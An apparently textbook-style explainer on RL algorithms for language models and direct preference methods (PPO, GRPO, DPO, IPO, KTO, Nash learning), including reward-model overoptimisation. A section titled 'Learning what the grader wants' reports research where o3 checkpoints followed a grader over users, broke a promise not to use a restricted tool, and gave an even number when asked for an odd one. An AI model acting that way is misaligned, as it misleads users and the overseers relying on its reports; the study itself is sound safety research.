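Both averages are over answers that the current policy writes, and β sets the price of moving away. Putting the two parts under one average gives

−β · E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)))]

The expression under the fraction line isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing by Z(x) turns it into a distribution, π\*:

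π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* maximizes the objective. The formula for π\* is the maximum-entropy formula for taxi routes, except that each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy instead of an equal share.

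Suppose only two answers are possible, and the better one earns 1 more than the other.

| β | Probability of the better answer, if it started at 50% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

With a small β, the model almost always gives the answer the reward model scores highest, even if the difference in scores is a mistake. A good answer that was rare under the reference policy remains rare if β is large, and an answer with zero probability under that policy stays at zero for any β.

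The formula for π\* doesn't give a practical way to sample from it, because computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 answers of 100 tokens. Training algorithms instead use a small sample of answers that the model generates.

### Estimating whether an answer was better than expected

The simplest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The model writes an answer, receives a total reward R (with the KL penalty already subtracted), and changes its parameters in the direction

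(R − b) · ∇log π(y | x)

The baseline b is an estimate of the reward the model normally gets for this prompt. Answers that score above it become more likely, and the others less likely. As in COACH, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but a good one makes individual updates less noisy. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from any partial answer, so that it can estimate an advantage for each token. PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage to more than 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer doesn't improve the training objective any further. The drawback is that training may need four large networks in memory: the language model, the reference policy,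 the reward model and the critic.

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, or RLOO, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are

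| Reward | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.33 | +1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

RLOO computes each answer's baseline from the other answers in the group, so its gradient estimate is unbiased. GRPO includes the answer in its own average, which only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters more. If the rewards were 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO's advantages would be ten times smaller, but GRPO's wouldn't change. GRPO therefore gives a group with nearly equal rewards as much weight as a group with large differences, which is a problem if the small differences are errors of the reward model.

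In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models need PPO's extra components. They varied how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions about later tokens instead of the reward the answer actually received. The less it relied on those predictions, the higher the reward. PPO's limit on policy changes took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made little difference. On summaries and assistant conversations, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters, a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also outperformed PPO throughout.

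They argue that PPO was designed for agents that start out acting at random, whose updates can be large and erratic. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Its training therefore needs less protection from noise, and the protection a critic provides isn't worth the errors it introduces.

*DeepSeekMath* gives another reason to drop the critic, which is hard to train accurately because it has to predict the outcome at every token while the reward model scores only the last one. Using GRPO with 64 sampled answers per question, the researchers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school maths problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder competition problems. DeepSeek, the company behind the paper, also used GRPO for a later general-purpose model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes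 that a critic is typically as large as the model it evaluates.

### When one score per answer isn't enough

Methods without a critic give every token in an answer the same credit. Suppose the corridor agent makes four runs of three, five, five and seven steps, with returns of −3, −5, −5 and −7. The group average is −5, so all seven steps of the last run get an advantage of −2, although five of them went forward. With an accurate critic, only the two steps back would get a negative advantage.

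The errors average out over many runs because forward steps are more common in the short runs, but longer tasks need more runs. The method also requires starting from the same state repeatedly, which is easy with a prompt but hard halfway through a conversation with a real person. A critic or another source of step-by-step information then becomes more useful. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

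Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead learns a Q-function for tokens offline, from a fixed set of texts with recorded rewards. Ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum over all 32,000 next tokens, most of which never follow a given text in the data, so their values would be guesses. ILQL bases its estimate on the better continuations that do occur, by penalising an estimate more for being too low than for being too high. When generating text, ILQL multiplies each token's usual probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage. It can thus combine good parts of different conversations in the data.

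The KL-regularised optimum has the same form when written token by token. The best achievable value of a partial answer, with the penalty included, is

V(s) = β · log E[exp(r / β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the answer. If half of those endings earn 1 and half earn 0, the value is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, because a model with a small penalty can steer towards the good endings. Q♯, a method from 2025, learns how these rewards are distributed and calculates the values from that. ArCHer, from 2024, learns values for whole turns of a conversation and uses them to train the policy that writes each turn.

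| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value of every partial answer | A critic can learn from a reward that comes at the end |
| RLOO | Value of the prompt, from the other answers | The model can answer the same prompt several times |
| GRPO | The same, rescaled by the group's spread | Small differences in reward deserve as much weight as large ones |
| ILQL | Value of each next token, from stored text | The stored text includes pieces of good answers |

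### Too much of a good reward

All of these algorithms optimise the reward model's score, which only predicts what people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against that prediction. This would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

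They tried PPO and a method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

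Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, yet it over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty, so the effect was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

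The gold score probably falls because the model starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of its training data, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the errors were independent of true quality and varied as much as it did, for example, half of any rise in the proxy's score would be real and half would be error, so the gold score would still go up.

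Fresh comparisons should therefore help, as they did with the Atari agents. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the second formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. This assumes a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Later work has found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and it worked there too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of human data limits the gain. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy within a KL distance K of the reference can gain at most

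σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

from M comparisons, where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference helps only until K reaches the second term, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That is very slow. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling the logarithm, which would turn a thousand comparisons into roughly a trillion.

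Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when labels had no noise. It still fitted well with noisy labels, although a plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers picked or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so their results don't cover real training, which changes the policy. The theory also assumes that people choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't show how much choosing pairs more cleverly could help.

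### Pessimism with fixed data

If no more comparisons will be collected, an algorithm can account for the reward model's uncertainty by being pessimistic, which means using the low end of each reward estimate's range. Suppose people have compared answers of type A thousands of times, and the reward model estimates their reward at 1 ± 0.1. They have compared type B only a few times, and its estimate is 1.5 ± 1. An algorithm that maximises the estimated reward selects B, while a pessimistic one compares 0.9 with 0.5 and selects A.

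Caution is useful here because the answer with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. If 100 answers are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average. When comparisons continue during training, the model writes more of the overrated answers, people judge them, and the error disappears, whereas with fixed data the error remains.

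Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a version of this in 2023 for rewards that are weighted sums of features. According to Aouad and colleagues, the usual Bradley–Terry fit converges to the true reward, but a policy trained on that fit can still fail, while a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data has enough coverage. Roughly, the comparisons have to include the sort of answers a good policy would give. They don't have to cover every bad answer, because pessimism steers the policy away from answers whose rewards are uncertain.

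For neural networks there is no exact formula for the uncertainty, so researchers often train several reward models and use the lowest or a conservative average of their scores. This reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, since reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

### AI feedback and checkable rewards

Reward for language models can also come from AI feedback, in which another model compares the answers, often by following written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used AI feedback for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the process can stay the same. AI feedback costs much less than human comparisons, but the trained model inherits the errors of the judging model and of whoever wrote the principles.

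A program can often check answers to maths and programming problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A person still sets the goal by choosing the questions and the test, but gives no feedback on the model's answers.

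According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL penalties have become less common with the move to checkable rewards, and many reasoning projects switch them off. That makes sense if the penalty mainly served to keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. A test of the final answer is harder to exploit, though a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning or find a loophole in the test.

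It is hard to tell how training at the leading laboratories now divides between human comparisons, AI feedback and checkable rewards. InstructGPT's reward came entirely from human rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues published the number of prompts for each stage, but there seems to be no comparable breakdown for the leading models of late 2026. Checkable rewards have clearly become a major part of training since InstructGPT. Their share would also be hard to define, because a checker scores one answer at a time, whereas a single human comparison affects every score the reward model later gives.

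### Learning what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an early stage of this problem. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training.

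A model whose goal is to do the task well behaves the same as one whose goal is a good grade, as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop and users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the user's. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work as well, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested.

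Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model followed the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was set against users or against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. So the model hadn't just become more sensitive to authority in general.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

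| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise, if graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When it had learned that graders reward honesty, the late version was the more honest of the two, so an ordinary honesty test could have scored it higher. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's account of the study, also reports a simpler case in which a late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt had described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

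The method also gave sensible results on models with habits the researchers already knew. An open model that others had trained to cheat on tests showed a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the original model. The trend for o3 varied in strength between evaluations, and the study covers a single training run. The versions studied also hadn't gone through the safety training that released models receive. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training would reliably solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants already earns a high reward, so training has nothing to correct.

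## Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct methods train the language model on the recorded comparisons by supervised learning, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Unlike PPO, RLOO and GRPO, they need neither a reward model nor a steady supply of new answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the logarithm of this formula and solve it for the reward:

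r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Let y₊ be the answer the person chose and y₋ the one they rejected, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The probability of the person's choice is then

P = σ(β · log(π\*(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β · log(π\*(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)))

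The DPO loss is −log P, with the model being trained substituted for the unknown π\*. Computing it requires the log-probability of each answer under both the model and the reference policy, which makes four numbers per comparison.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the strength of the update is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer being preferred. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

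Writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't limit which comparisons or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such rewards contains a log-ratio of this kind.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose the reference policy gives both answers a probability of 0.2. The table shows two ways the model could change, with β = 1.

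| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | P | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% | 0 |
| First change | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.05 |
| Second change | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.12 |

(The last column assumes that the other answers keep their relative probabilities.)

Both changes make the chosen answer three times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is 0.29 in both cases. But the second change makes the chosen answer less likely than it was before training, and moves a fifth of all probability to answers that nobody compared. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that getting these ratios right doesn't show that a model's answers have improved.

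A KL penalty computed on the model's own answers would be larger for the second change. DPO's loss is derived from an objective that includes this penalty, but DPO training doesn't measure how far the model actually is from the reference policy.

The probability of the chosen answers should fall somewhat during training. When no fine-tuned model is available, Rafailov and colleagues create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If that policy matched the distribution of those answers exactly, no other policy could give them a higher average log-probability, so further training could only lower it. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, but the comparisons don't show where it goes.

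### IPO: certain preferences without infinite scores

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace another problem to the Bradley–Terry link between scores and probabilities. Under this link, the policy's reward is measured by the log-odds that its answer wins. Raising the chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. An answer that always wins must score infinitely higher than its rival, and no KL penalty can offset that difference.

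Such certainty is common in real data. Even if 80% of people would prefer one answer, a dataset with a single vote on that pair records a win rate of 100% or 0%.

Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, replaces the log-odds with the plain probability of winning. Its loss for one comparison is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplying by β, and τ takes the place of β. DPO can always lower its loss by making h larger, whereas IPO gives h a target and penalises the model for overshooting it. The table shows where training ends if one of two answers always wins and both start at 50%.

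| Strength of the penalty | Winner's final probability, DPO | Winner's final probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three answers, using one comparison of each pair, with results that formed a consistent ranking. The DPO policy learned to always give the top answer, however strong the penalty, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The researchers think the two-stage method suffers less from this problem because its reward model, which is usually regularised, fits the comparisons imperfectly and never reaches infinite scores. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

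### KTO: single answers instead of pairs

*KTO* (2024) does not need pairs of answers, only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, as a thumbs-up button in a chatbot provides. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Raheja and Pochhi (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026) classify KTO's loss as asymmetric because it can weight good and bad answers differently.

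KTO compares an answer's log-ratio with a baseline, the model's current KL divergence from the reference policy. A good answer contributes σ(β · (log-ratio − baseline)), and a bad answer contributes σ(β · (baseline − log-ratio)). Training maximises the weighted sum of these terms.

This distinguishes the two changes in the earlier table. With β = 1 and equal weights, the good answer contributes 0.59 after the first change and 0.40 after the second, while the bad answer contributes 0.68 and 0.82. The total is slightly higher for the first change, 1.27 against 1.22, whereas DPO gives both changes the same value.

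### Nash learning: preferences without a score

DPO assumes that each answer has a score, and IPO ranks answers by how often they win against a fixed set of others. Neither can represent a cycle of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows how a cycle can arise even when no individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of people prefer answer A to B, a third prefer B to C, and a third prefer C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Then A beats B with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

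Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 2/3 of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 means a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the 2/3 win rates.

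Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of gap, which they measure by how far the log-odds around triples of answers are from adding up to zero. The gap can occur even when people's preferences give a consistent ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C 88% of the time, but the actual rate may be lower.

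Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as Wang and colleagues did for cyclic preferences. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

Now suppose the group that prefers C to A shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each. A gets a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always gives A. The Nash solution gives A and C with a probability of 35% each and B with 30%. Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture reflects a divided population better. It also changes gradually with the size of the groups, whereas the score-maximising policy can jump from one answer to another.

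A model that learns only to beat its latest version may move from A to C to B and back to A without reaching the solution. In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues instead use a blend of the current model and the reference policy as the opponent. The model and the opponent each write an answer, and the reward is the predicted chance that the model's answer wins, minus one half and a KL penalty. For the version with a KL penalty, Munos and colleagues prove that the distance to the solution after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T.

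Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarising forum posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A model trained against an opponent that leaned slightly towards the reference policy beat the standard RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. A model trained only against its current version won 49%, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. They caution that the methods used different learned models of preference and weren't carefully tuned, so these figures mainly show that the approach works in practice.

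Later work has tried to find the solution more efficiently. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives another algorithm whose latest policy approaches it. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that minimising IPO's loss on fresh comparisons is equivalent to searching for the solution by self-play. On recorded comparisons, IPO instead trains against a fixed opponent.

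### Contrastive preference learning for robots and games

DPO's constant cancels only if both answers start from the same prompt, but two clips of a robot often start in different states, and chance may affect what happens in them. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the constant by assuming that people judge clips by regret, as participants in the delivery-game experiment seemed to do.

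The method assumes that the best policy also earns a small bonus for randomness, with weight α. Its advantage for any action is then exactly α · log π\*(a | s). A segment's regret is the negative sum of its advantages, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P = σ(α · Σ log π(a | s) over the chosen segment − α · Σ log π(a | s) over the rejected segment)

Training raises P, again by supervised learning. It needs no reward function, Q-function or dynamics model.

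Summed rewards don't distinguish between two steps in the corridor, forward from cell 1 and back from cell 2. If the policy goes forward 80% of the time in both cells and α = 1, contrastive preference learning predicts that 80% of people will choose the forward step. Training on that choice makes the policy more likely to go forward in cell 1 and less likely to go back in cell 2. This method can't create a positive circuit because the agent never adds up rewards.

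The loss still depends only on the difference between the two segments' sums, so a policy that goes forward from cell 1 only 40% of the time and back from cell 2 only 10% of the time gives the same prediction as the first policy, although it usually goes the wrong way in cell 1. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1. With 0.5, the input to σ is 0.58 for the first policy and 0.23 for the second, so the first has the lower loss.

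The method also inherits the regret model's assumption that raters recognise the best behaviour.

### DPO as a Q-function for tokens

DPO treats an answer as one action, but a language model chooses it token by token. In 2024, Rafailov and three colleagues showed that DPO also has a token-level interpretation. At the KL-regularised optimum, each token satisfies

β · log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

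so its log-ratio is an advantage. Adding up the advantages in an answer gives the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is β · log Z(x), the constant that cancels in DPO.

Suppose an answer's reward is 1 or 0 depending only on its first token, and the reference policy chooses each of two possible first tokens half the time. At β = 1, the prompt has a value of 0.62. The good token has an advantage of 0.38 and a probability of 73% under the best policy, and the bad token has an advantage of −0.62 and a probability of 27%. Every later token has an advantage of 0. In principle, DPO can therefore learn which token mattered from labels on whole answers.

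In practice, the loss depends only on the sum over each answer's tokens, so a single comparison doesn't determine how that sum is divided among them. As with reward models trained on clips, the learner has to infer the division from many comparisons, preferably of answers that begin the same way and then diverge.

### Are DPO and the two-stage method equivalent?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the two-stage objective, so DPO and the two-stage method should have the same best policy if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues prove that the best policies coincide even without this assumption, as long as some reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. This is because a policy's DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward it implies. The condition fails when an answer always wins, because its score then grows without limit.

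Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published a theorem in May 2026 that sets a stricter condition. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. A positive δ means that the policy favours the answer people chose. If the chosen answer earns Δr more, the best policy under the KL penalty has

δ\* = δ_ref + Δr/β

According to the theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ\* is positive for every pair in the data, meaning that the RLHF-optimal policy favours the human-preferred answer in each pair.

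Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 20%, so δ_ref is −3, and suppose Δr is 1. At β = 0.1, δ\* is 7 and the condition holds. At β = 0.5, δ\* is −1, so the best policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times as often as the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues argue that in the second case DPO rewards a policy for improving on the reference policy rather than for agreeing with people. A policy with δ = −2 has a lower DPO loss than the reference policy, even though it still favours the rejected answer. They add that the gradient weakens as δ rises towards 0, which can leave the policy stuck there.

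The "only if" half of this theorem is hard to reconcile with Azar and colleagues' proof if "equivalent" means having the same best policy. With β = 0.5 and enough votes on each pair, the DPO loss in the example is lowest at δ = −1, where the RLHF objective is highest. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favours the rejected answer here and call that the correct trade-off between reward and distance. The trap also slows training in the example but doesn't stop it. The weight on the update starts at 0.50 and, when δ reaches 0, has fallen to 0.18 with β = 0.5 or 0.43 with β = 0.1.

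The condition is more useful as a warning about the reference policy. If that policy gives good answers a much lower probability than bad ones and the penalty is high, neither method will make the good answers more likely than the bad ones. To address this, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two benchmarks of conversational skill.

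| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

IPO and KTO each make a weaker assumption than DPO, but both scored lower in the test. The training data consisted of pairs, so the test did not measure KTO's ability to learn without them.

### Limited models and missing answers

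These results about best policies assume a model that can represent any policy. Wills and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gopalan and colleagues showing that restrictions on the policy can prevent DPO from representing the true reward, even when people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a policy can't tell two prompts apart. Answer A has a reward 1 higher than B's for the first prompt, and B has a reward 3 higher than A's for the second. Users send both prompts equally often, but 90% of the comparisons concern the first. A reward model that can distinguish the prompts learns both differences, and maximising expected reward then leads the policy to favour B. DPO must fit a single probability to all the comparisons, and it favours A because people chose A in about 66% of them. DPO weights the prompts by how often they appear in the comparisons, whereas the two-stage method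 can weight them by how often users send them and how much reward a wrong answer loses.

The other condition is coverage: the data must include the kinds of answers the trained model might give. Azar and colleagues describe a case with three answers in which no comparison includes the third. The loss then determines only the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so a policy that never gives the third answer can have the same loss as one that gives it 99% of the time.

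Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering the answers of every policy the learner might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. When an online learner drifts towards an answer missing from the data, it generates that answer during training, so the KL penalty applies to it. Song and colleagues' hybrid method adds this check to DPO by measuring the KL divergence on answers the model has just generated, which need no human labels.

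### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. In 22 training runs across all the methods, DPO earned the most reward at every distance from the reference policy. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods optimize the same objective, so this suggests that PPO did not reach the optimum.

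In the second task, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness). PPO got much worse at high temperatures, but DPO didn't. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six percentage points from 272 responses. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against reference summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

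The third task, answering one-turn requests, didn't properly compare DPO with PPO. The researchers couldn't find settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat an untuned base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

These experiments show that DPO could match PPO as many people ran it in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons favoured reinforcement learning. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains, and Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better in dialogue and programming. RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues' simpler alternative to PPO, also outperformed DPO. Raheja and Pochhi attribute PPO's advantage to preference data that isn't diverse enough, an explanation consistent with the theorem on coverage.

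### What iterative training recovers

Iterative DPO brings back the separate preference model and the sampling from the language model during training, both of which DPO removed. It first trains the preference model on the human comparisons. The language model then generates several answers to each new prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the language model on these pairs. The cycle repeats with the updated language model.

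Iterative DPO usually outperforms offline DPO when both start from the same human comparisons, even though its extra labels contain no new information about people. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a controlled test to find out why in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. As in the over-optimisation experiments, a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons and later scored the answers of language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

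Zhang and colleagues found that the separate preference model matters, in addition to the usual explanation that the model learns from its own mistakes. The preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's log-ratios did, and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 answers. When they flipped labels at random in another test, DPO could memorise the random labels completely, while the separate model stayed at chance. A reward model adds a single output to the network, but DPO represents preferences through the probabilities of every token, so it has far more ways to fit noise.

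They then built an offline method, DP3O, that uses the preference model without generating new answers. DPO treats every choice as certain, whereas DP3O can train on the preference model's estimate, such as a 70% chance that one answer is preferred to the other. The table compares the methods, and its results for iterative DPO are from after three rounds.

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the chosen answers in the data | Training time | Wins against the starting model, 30% of labels flipped | Same, 45% flipped |
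|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours | 66.0% | 52.1% |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours | 71.4% | 54.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours | 67.2% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, DP3O closes about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, averaged over the two measures. The other half presumably comes from training on new answers. When 45% of the labels are wrong, iterative DPO is far worse than the starting model, because each round trains on the preference model's mistakes as if they were certain. The main experiments favour the separate preference model in one respect, because it and the gold model both follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

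On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.3% when trained with DP3O and 18.2% when trained with DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 17.6% and 15.1%. These gains are smaller than those in the controlled test. IPO again scored below DPO on both models.

### When to use the direct route

DPO is attractive mainly because it is simpler than PPO and needs less compute and memory. It uses two networks, the model and the reference policy, while PPO may need four. The reference policy's log-probabilities can be computed once, before training. The model doesn't generate answers during training, and there is no critic to tune. Rafailov and colleagues got their summarisation results with almost no tuning of β and without the extra unlabelled prompts that PPO used. A small team may well get a better model from well-run DPO than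 from badly tuned PPO.

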